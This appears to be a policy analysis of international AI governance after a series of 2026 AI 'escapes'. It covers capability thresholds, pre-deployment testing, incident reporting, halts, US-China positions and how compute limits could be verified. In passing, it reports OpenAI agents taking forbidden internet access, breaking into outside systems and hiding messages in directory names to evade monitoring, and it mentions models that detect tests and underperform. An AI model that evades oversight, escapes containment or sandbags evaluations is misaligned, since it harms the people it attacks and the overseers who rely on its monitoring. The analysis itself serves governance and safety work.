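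A convention with separate protocols helps governments start, because they can sign the general part while still arguing about the rest, but it also makes it easy for them to go no further. Ozone negotiators agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Climate negotiators adopted a framework in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, and without the United States. AI looks more like climate change, since the safety protocol would ask the leading states to give up far more than the ozone rules asked of companies that made spray cans and refrigerators. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the protocol first and make it universal later, so even this plan might begin as a coalition.

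Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, brought a similar idea to the UN in September 2026, proposing a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. His models were the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He would start with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and on reporting incidents across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to open negotiations, Biometric Update reports. Governments would still have to settle whether a test done in one country counts in another, and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

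Singapore's plan is more likely to succeed than the Canadian one, at least in the next few years, because it starts modestly. Before the council and commission in the Canadian plan could set any sensible limit, they would need the test methods that Singapore wants to compare.

### Legitimacy, speed and weak compromises

The best argument for a universal body is that a loss of control could harm people in every country, and only a universal body would give all their governments a vote. A lasting agreement may also need the help of countries that host data centres or could publish a dangerous model, and a government that helped write the rules is more likely to enforce them at home.

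Giving each government one vote still represents people imperfectly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and some governments do not answer to their people at all. The campaign group Democracy Without Borders therefore wants global citizens' assemblies on AI and a parliamentary assembly at the UN, according to Biometric Update. These assemblies might bring in views that diplomats ignore, but they would take years to set up, and governments would still have to act on the results.

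A formal vote also gives little influence to a country that cannot follow the negotiation. Small delegations often have too few people to attend meetings that run at the same time. At the World Trade Organization, a few large economies have often agreed on the important texts in private and then presented them to everyone else. African ministers refused to accept a text made this way in 1999, and the talks in Seattle collapsed. Excluding countries from the real negotiation can therefore slow a universal body down as well as weaken its legitimacy. A fund for technical advisers, or joint delegations for several small states, would reduce the problem cheaply.

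Poorer countries are already better represented in some technical forums. At a June meeting of the International Telecommunication Union's security standards group, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from World Bank client countries. The group now has 25 projects on AI agents, up from eight a year earlier, and its work includes ways to monitor and suspend the agents. But it cannot decide who has to use its standards.

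The main objection to relying on the UN is that it is too slow. According to an essay in UN Today, a binding global regime is not imminent, because states with competing interests would have to reach consensus while the technology advances in months. Even the Montreal Protocol, which was unusually quick, took effect more than 15 months after it was adopted. If the complexity of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the Scientific Panel estimates, it would grow roughly five- to fifteen-fold in that time. Even if governments agreed on a treaty quickly, it would therefore need a fast procedure for updating its rules, such as the aviation council's.

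Consensus also tends to produce weak texts, since the least willing state decides how far everyone goes. A majority vote avoids this but may produce a strong treaty that the important states never join, like the treaty banning nuclear weapons. No voting system solves this problem for rules that restrain frontier developers, because the United States and China can always stay out. A universal body can do more about rules that place little burden on those two states and that everyone else badly needs.

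A duty to warn other countries is the clearest example. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Swedish instruments detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. Five months later, members of the IAEA adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It needed only three ratifications and took effect within about a month. Under a similar convention for AI, the American government would have had to warn Australia about the intrusion into Australia's Medicare website as soon as it knew. It would also have needed a law requiring OpenAI to report the intrusion to it first.

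## What common standards would say and why rival states do not agree on them

Four standards recur in proposals on loss of control: capability thresholds, pre-deployment testing, prohibitions or halts, and a duty to warn other countries. Each standard has to specify what a developer or government must do, who checks it, and what decision follows. Proposals are often clear about the required action but vague about the decision, and the decision also gives rival states the most to disagree about.

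### Capability thresholds

Under common standards, a developer would have to determine whether its model has reached an agreed level of ability, and a national authority would confirm the result. If the model has reached that level, stricter duties would apply, such as outside testing or a halt.

Existing laws mostly use training compute as a stand-in for ability, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then by six. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in California's law.

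Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can pick up many of its skills with little compute. A compute threshold works better as a quick way to decide which models to test.

A threshold based on ability needs a test, and the details of the test can decide the result. Suppose states agree that extra duties apply if a model copies itself to an outside server in at least 5% of 200 attempts. The developer counts 8 successes, or 4%. A government institute gives the model better tools and counts 13, or 6.5%. Either the tools or chance might explain the difference, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would usually score between 7 and 13. A treaty would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and whose count is binding. Both counts could also be too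 low if the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

### Pre-deployment testing

Under a testing standard, a developer may not release a model until someone has assessed its dangerous abilities and safeguards. The developer can do this itself, but it has a reason to be lenient. A national institute or an independent firm is more credible, provided it gets enough time and a version of the model without safeguards.

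The standard also has to define deployment. To cover models like the July agents, which OpenAI was still testing, it would have to require developers to run the tests before a model first works as an agent inside the company, and probably again during training.

If a model fails a test, an authority could forbid its release, allow it with conditions, or only publish the findings. If the law requires only publication, a developer can legally release a model that failed. Requiring a pass mark for release would prevent this, but it would make the tester's judgment worth billions of dollars to the developer.

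Rival states must also decide whether to believe each other's test results. Chinese officials would want to see the evidence behind an American certificate, and that evidence might show how to misuse the model. Testing its own models by a shared, published method and exchanging only the verdicts would be safer for each country. But developers could then train their models to pass the published test, and neither government would know how far to trust the verdicts.

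### Incident reporting

A reporting standard requires a developer to tell its government about a serious incident, and the government to warn others at risk, who can then fix the flaw or disconnect a system. The developer's regulator decides whether the tests that caused the incident may continue.

A definition based on harm would leave out near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. Aviation handles these well. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. An AI developer that must report every near miss to an agency that can fine it has a reason not to look for them. A compulsory system for serious incidents and a confidential one for everything else would work better.

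### Prohibitions and halts

A prohibition forbids something outright, such as letting an AI system copy itself without permission. A halt stops work that would otherwise be legal, usually because a model has crossed a threshold or failed a test. The developer has to stop the training run or switch off the model, and its government needs the power to enforce this. States would want the condition for resuming work written down beforehand, for instance that an outside team has spent a month trying to break the new safeguards and failed. Otherwise a rival could prolong the halt for its own advantage.

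A halt that begins at a capability threshold divides the United States and China more directly than any of the other three standards. Suppose an American company reaches the threshold six months before a Chinese one. If each company has to stop only when it reaches the threshold itself, the Chinese company can catch up, which gives the United States a reason to reject the rule. If both must stop as soon as either reaches it, the American company keeps its lead. China then has a reason to object, because it must restrain a company whose model is not yet dangerous and keep that company in second place.

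### How European, American and Chinese rules compare

The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice cover all four points. The United States has no comparable federal law. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that the government had "engaged frontier labs on testing and evaluation", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. But that work is voluntary, as is the accord companies signed at the White House a few days later.

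California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. China regulates generative AI mainly through 2023 measures that cover services offered to the public, and it has separate rules on reporting cyber incidents.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When duties begin | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | When a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, whatever the model's size |
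| Testing | Developer evaluates the model. The code adds outside evaluators in most cases | Developer publishes its safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments | Provider assesses security before launch, mostly by checking content |
| Incident reports | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within hours for serious cyber incidents, whether or not AI is involved |
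| Halts | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power to halt a model | Authorities can suspend a service |

The three governments' rules are most similar where they require the least. All three want developers to assess risks and report some incidents, but they have different harms in mind. China's technical standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions. A chatbot could pass these tests and still be able to break out of a sandbox. A Chinese governance framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and recommends that people be able to stop a system in an emergency, but it is non-binding guidance.

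California's law is more specific about control but would still leave out many incidents. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which the July break-in did not. The break-in might have counted under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, because the agents hid messages in directory names. The European code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is uncertain whether the code applies to a model that is not yet on sale.

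OpenAI would have met both of these deadlines, because they run from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI went public a day after realising that its agents were responsible. Its more serious failure was missing the signs since May, which a reporting deadline alone would not have corrected. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion either. A common standard would add most by requiring developers to watch for escapes and by extending warnings to foreign victims.

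Developers that sign the code also promise to proceed only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable, which is the nearest thing to a halt before any harm occurs. The June order against Anthropic showed that the US government can use export controls to stop a model without a safety law, but the government has no published test for when to do so.

### What experts from rival countries have agreed

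Scientists have agreed more easily than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, began in England in October 2023. Participants at that first meeting called for governments to register the most capable models and to require that any system that crossed a red line be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

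At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. No system should unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do these things. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, both signed.

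These lines are useful because they describe behaviour that neither government wants, but a treaty would need more precise wording. "Unduly" could mean almost anything. "Should be able to" bans an ability, so a model could cross the line on cyberattacks without attacking anyone. Judging by the July agents, some models may already have done so. If the line forbade only actual attacks that caused serious losses, the July break-in probably would not violate it. The signatories also spoke only for themselves, so the statement shows that Chinese and American experts can agree on the danger, but not that either government would accept the drawbacks of acting on it.

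The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 only sets priorities for research. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on them at a meeting in Singapore. The priorities cover assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Competitors can endorse these priorities without giving anything up, and the research includes methods that any serious threshold or test would need.

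Even joint research can help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether a joint project might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verification are the most suitable areas for cooperation.

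American and Chinese engineers could write much of an incident-reporting or containment standard together now, but the most revealing tests would have to stay national. An agreed procedure for isolating an AI agent reveals little about how good anyone's models are. Joint tests for biological weapons knowledge are riskier, because the questions and correct answers could help someone build a weapon. Shared research on making models follow instructions reliably would reduce the danger of losing control, but it would also make a rival's military systems more useful.

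### The American position

In February 2026 Kratsios told an audience in India that the United States "totally rejects global governance of artificial intelligence", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He repeated this position at the Security Council on 23 September, after the summer's escapes. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he saw no reason to pause development and warned that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". He said Americans would make their own laws and other countries should do the same.

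This objection applies to an international regulator and to a slowdown, but it leaves room for common standards, since two countries could pass identical testing laws without an international body overseeing them. However, the United States has no such federal law for other countries to match, and the administration has tried to stop individual American states from writing their own.

Trump has been less consistent. On 24 September, before meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). He claimed China took the same view. In Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against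 robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist", which would mean he opposed strong rules of any kind. But he probably said "globalist", since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also has that word.

After the summit he sounded much more open. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). At the White House on 20 November he said that super intelligence "may be too super", so the two leaders would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. The remarks show that he does not object to guardrails so long as he and Xi set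 them and they cost American companies little.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that guardrails and the AI race were "very different" matters, and that keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. This may be true of a promise about launching attacks, but it is not true of a halt in training or a test that delays a release, because either would slow the leader down. If Bessent's distinction guides American policy, the guardrails will probably cover warnings, reporting and military decisions, but not the pace of development.

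### The Chinese position

Xi has repeatedly endorsed human control of AI. In the summer he called for AI to be "always under human control" and for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, The Standard reports. In Shenzhen he again asked the United States to help guard against safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China is also open to oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and this openness is its clearest difference from the American position.

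So far these statements have required little of China. A UN process would be slow, and China would have many friendly votes in it. EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's own account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. China has not offered to require domestic testing of frontier models for loss of control, which it could do without waiting for other states.

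China's domestic plans also leave little room for a slowdown. A State Council plan from August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government wants to manage the risks of rapid adoption without postponing it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for human control of AI, but it also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. China therefore sees access to American chips as part of AI governance, while the United States treats chips as a matter of national security and prefers to discuss them separately.

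Some Americans doubt that China means what it says. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks backed by maximum pressure on export controls. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says China used earlier talks mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. She suggests judging China's seriousness by whether it sends technical experts. That test is sensible, though the earlier choice of diplomats may only show that the Chinese government had not yet taken AI seriously. China could also question the seriousness of the United States, whose president rejected guardrails in September and announced them in November.

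### Chips and copied models

The American chip rule of 16 November targets overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An obvious one would be to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times reports that China's suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month.

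The rule's timing had little to do with AI safety. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, and the public was angry about chips that smugglers had allegedly diverted there. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm that anger without antagonising China too much. Chinese officials also heard Trump say that week that the United States might sell them Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. They would struggle to say what American policy was or how they could change it.

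This is a serious problem for McGuire's strategy. Pressure produces a concession only if the other side expects relief in return, and the United States has not publicly offered to relax chip controls in exchange for safety rules. Trump may also be unable to make such a trade. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill, and a president cannot simply waive a law written to limit his discretion.

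Supporters answer that the controls work. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and copying slowed Chinese progress within weeks. But the column is sceptical, and points out that Chinese developers' use of data centres in friendly countries may have let the United States observe their work. If the new rule drives that work back to China, American officials will know less about it. A widening lead would help the United States in the race but give China more reason to suspect that safety rules are another way to hold it back.

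The dispute over copying is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American officials see such copying as theft of expensive research. It also affects safety, because the new model can acquire the original's skills without its safeguards.

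Distillation is a particular obstacle to joint testing. A Chinese institute that wanted to examine an American model thoroughly would send it a very large number of difficult questions and save the answers, which is also how a company would copy it. A developer such as Anthropic could not easily distinguish testing from copying, and the American government would probably refuse access. The testers could avoid this problem by working on the developer's premises and taking home only their scores, but they would then have to trust the developer to show them the real model.

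Accusations about whose models are dangerous add to the mistrust. Bessent said on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, but the best-documented escapes of the summer came from American companies. He may have been thinking of criminals who use Chinese open-weight models, which is a fair concern about misuse. But a negotiator who believes only the other side's systems are dangerous will propose rules that require only that side to change.

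### Words, secrets, companies and the Senate

Even the word "safety" can mislead negotiators. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials use it for political stability and control of information as well as for accidents. A joint promise to keep AI "safe" could therefore oblige China to stop models from criticising the government, while an American reader would expect it to stop them from escaping human control. Negotiators could avoid much of this confusion by defining terms through observable events, such as "an agent gained access to a computer without its owner's permission", which translates better than "an unsafe system".

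Secrecy is harder to overcome. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would also object to such access. Secrecy impedes a halt or a capability threshold more than it impedes incident reporting, because a victim can often see an attack without access to the model behind it.

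Companies can also weaken rules before governments start to negotiate, because officials depend on them for most of the facts about their models. Huang, whose company earned more by selling more chips, had an outsized role in shaping the White House's policy on China and AI, according to Business Standard. But at the same Security Council meeting where Kratsios rejected global governance, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to cooperate and said no single country should dominate AI. Industry pressure alone therefore does not explain an American refusal to sign rules.

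American treaty law is another obstacle. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can block one. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 and has never approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor can abandon it just as easily, as happened with the Paris climate agreement. China would therefore have to decide how much to give up in return for an American commitment that might last two years.

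Congress could make American duties more durable by enacting a testing or reporting standard as ordinary law. This would need a simple majority in the House and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate. It would also fit Kratsios's insistence that Americans write their own rules. Congress is divided about how far to go. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which goes well beyond anything the White House has discussed.

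### Seventeen years of talks on cyberattacks

The United States, China and Russia have already negotiated about dangerous software that crosses borders. A UN group of government experts from 15 countries began work on state behaviour in cyberspace in 2004 but failed to agree on a report the next year. A later group agreed in 2013 that international law applies online, and in 2015 a group of 20 countries, including all three powers, endorsed 11 voluntary norms.

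Under the norms, states should not attack critical infrastructure that another country's public depends on, should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and should help a country under attack if it asks. Rivals could accept these norms because each feared being a victim and none had to open its own systems to inspection.

In 2017 the experts failed to agree on how the laws of self-defence and armed conflict apply to cyberattacks. The General Assembly then set up both a process proposed by Russia, open to every member, and a new expert group that the United States wanted. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. After 17 years of on-and-off negotiations, states had a common vocabulary and 11 non-binding norms, but no means of checking compliance.

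The norms have had some use, since governments cite them when they accuse each other. But in December 2015, within six months of the agreement on infrastructure, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

For AI, this suggests that rivals could agree fairly soon to help each other's victims and to leave hospitals and power grids alone. But the norm on territory would need to change, because it applies when a state *knowingly* allows wrongful acts, and the American government did not know what OpenAI's agents were doing. A useful version would require a state to make its developers look for escaped agents and stop them.

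### Whether it will take a crisis

In a paper written in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face incident, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits and clearer principles cannot overcome the present deadlock, and that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A crisis gives governments less time to decide and makes it harder for any one of them to refuse to agree. Their examples of such crises include Chernobyl, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers around the world in May 2017.

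The record is more mixed than this list suggests. Within months of Chernobyl, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports. The financial crisis led to tighter rules for banks fairly quickly, partly because central bankers had worked together on such rules since the 1970s. Wilkinson and colleagues say the WannaCry attack strengthened national cyber agencies and helped clarify norms, but the UN's cyber experts failed to agree a month after it struck. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the response to COVID-19 as a warning, and governments did not adopt a pandemic treaty until May 2025.

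The events of 2026 partly test the Chatham House argument. After the summer's escapes, the United States and China promised each other a warning line, companies accepted voluntary audits, and middle powers called for control, but no government agreed to a binding international limit. This fits the argument, because both the damage and the response were modest. Trump's turn towards guardrails in November also followed a series of technology outages in the United States that led him to replace the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ. The outages may have influenced him, but so may the midterm elections or his wish for a good summit.

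Relying on a crisis to bring about agreement is dangerous if the first serious loss of control cannot be reversed. Even a lesser disaster could make agreement harder. If one government mistook another's accident for an attack, both might speed up their programmes out of fear. Chernobyl did not raise suspicion of an attack, because the reactor had plainly failed in the country that built it.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaty texts in separable parts and agree on red lines before a crisis, and to give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. They also want governments and companies to prepare ways to shut models down, exchange information through trusted channels, and plan how to explain a crisis to the public without blaming the wrong party.

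The two states could prepare some common standards without agreeing on the difficult questions. They could have a short convention on notification ready to sign, with a definition of an incident that engineers from both countries have tested on past cases. National institutes could agree on how to preserve an agent's logs, so that investigators on both sides would accept the same evidence of an accident. A draft agreement on halts would be more contentious, but the states could at least write the conditions for restarting before anyone knows whose model will have to stop.

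## How rival states could check and enforce the rules

Even when rival states both fear losing control of AI, an agreement to hold back is hard to keep unless each can check that the other is complying. This checking is called verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse limits altogether without it, because a state that holds back alone falls behind and may still suffer from a rival's accident. Their RAND working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not been peer reviewed when they released it.

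Monitoring cannot make a state want limits, though. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a state confident of a lasting lead would gain nothing by warning its rival of its progress. Monitoring is more attractive when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

### Why states resist inspection

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and never reached a full ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed that summer, did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Daley argues that no expert could have worked out the right number,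 because each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept, and inspections could also be used for spying.

Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to reassure a rival can also show it where to strike. This problem is worse for some technologies than others. A missile silo stays in one place and has one purpose, so a satellite can check it without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines one may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

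An AI data centre is large, uses a lot of power and is hard to move, but the same chips might serve paying customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. To check a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips the operator has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and how a company organises its most valuable work.

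Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. If software can infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, the inspected state will hand over fewer of them. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the treaty can present every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. Daley proposes a partial remedy he calls filterability, which means that monitors should be able to separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

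Filtering inspection results to show only whether a rival is within the limit would reveal much less about its capabilities than a full inspection. This might also make the race safer if rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### What each method can establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that a state would have to prove:

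1. It trained and ran its declared models in the way it described.
2. Those models have the required properties, such as a passing score on an agreed test.
3. Its known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A state that wanted to cheat would falsify the claim that others check least well. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a lie about any of the first three claims but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would hide a data centre and face about a 40% chance of being caught. Spending more on checking the first three claims would barely change that.

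| Method | What it can establish | Maturity | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | How many chips exist and who holds them | Feasible soon for new chips, harder for those already sold | Chipmaking states for new chips, every state with a large stock for old ones |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are running | Long used for weapons, new for AI | The host state |
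| Satellite and power observation | Whether a large data centre exists and roughly how much it is used | Available now | Nobody for satellite images, the host state for detailed power data |
| Records of computing work | What a declared cluster computed | Mostly still research | The host state, the operator and often the chip designer |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects, false declarations and neglected safety rules | Available now, but of uncertain reliability | The host state, which must let its people speak |

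#### Registering and locating chips

New chips are the easiest to register because few factories make them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that monitors track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. They note that two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory these chips need, so inspectors could check memory sales against chip sales. China's growing chip industry would need separate inspectors.

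Some chips could also help confirm their own location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes firmware that measures how long signals take to arrive from several known points. This would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in, but it would not reveal what the chip was computing.

Satellites can find large sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily reveal undeclared data centres, but Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They consider a site with 100,000 chips hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Their view that detection depends on size is more convincing, since a small data centre looks much like any other commercial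 building. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement and stress that learning what a data centre does takes much more than finding it.

#### Going inside

Inspectors have monitored sensitive sites before without having full access to them. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Uppsala University (2026). Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could weigh vehicles, and in some cases X-ray them, but could not enter the plants.

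Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. From these they could tell that the chips were busy, but probably not whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They would need to go inside or see reliable records to find that out.

The number of sites would be manageable if only large data centres counted. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, Uppsala University reports. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban works with about 100 international civil servants. But governments could not simply give such a body the job of enforcing AI rules. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* explains that the chemical weapons body wants AI companies to cooperate on chemical risks but cannot make them submit their model tests for outside review.

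#### Checking what the chips computed

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check a declared computation. In the first, security features built into the chips would keep a trace of the work for confidential analysis. This could provide the most complete information, but each government would have to trust the chip's designer, and China has little reason to trust an American one. Older chips without these features might need to be replaced.

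A second option is a separate device that intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with what the operator declared. Engineers from both countries could examine the device before installation and could add some versions to existing chips.

The third uses sensors, such as power meters, to estimate a data centre's total computing. If the readings implied 100 units of work in a month but the declared jobs accounted for only 80, inspectors would ask about the other 20. They could also repeat part of a declared job on a small cluster that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched.

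None of these is ready for use between hostile states. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study, estimate that good on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then need more time to make new chips or modify old ones. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up this work so governments have the tools if they decide to negotiate. This seems sensible even for people who doubt there will be a treaty.

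#### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. A large training run involves many people, and any of them might report a violation. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer or government.

Employees may be the best source of evidence on whether developers follow many of the rules on loss of control. Electricity use wouldn't show whether developers were isolating their agents and reading the messages between them, as a rule might require. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' forbidden internet access in May, for example, could have told an outside interviewer about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

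But China would probably learn more about American laboratories from this method than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. American AI researchers often criticise their employers in public, whereas a Chinese researcher who reported a state-backed project to foreigners would risk prison. American negotiators would therefore want technical checks as well.

All these methods work best on activities that use thousands of chips for months. A stolen or published model can run on far fewer chips, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale use. It is therefore much easier to verify that nobody is training a forbidden model than to verify that nobody is running one.

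### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

A treaty might require inspection of any training run that uses 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its rated speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One chip would take about 7,900 years to complete the run, so a developer would need about 29,000 to finish in 100 days. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips would cost around $900 million.

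Inspectors could find this kind of project. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. If that continued, an equally capable model would soon need much less computing, even if chips didn't improve.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
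| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 MW | $300 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $100 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW | $33 million |

After three years, the project would have shrunk from a size that intelligence services could probably detect to one that Scher and colleagues are unsure they could detect. By then, a limit fixed at 10²⁶ operations would allow a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ today. To keep the permitted level of capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Each cut would subject smaller companies to the rules, and probably more countries, whose governments might object to rules that had not affected them when they signed.

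The chip register would also have to become more accurate. American computing power equalled more than a million H100s in 2025, so a register that missed 3% of it would leave enough chips untracked for the original run. A year later, missing 1% would be enough.

Inspectors would also need access to more states. Few governments or companies could spend $900 million on chips for one project, and most that could are in the United States and China or rent computing power in a handful of other countries. Companies or large universities in dozens of countries could spend $33 million. Under the race model, there is some reason to ignore these latecomers, because better methods also help the leaders stay ahead. But if the danger comes from the weakest link, any latecomer able to build a system capable of escaping matters, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

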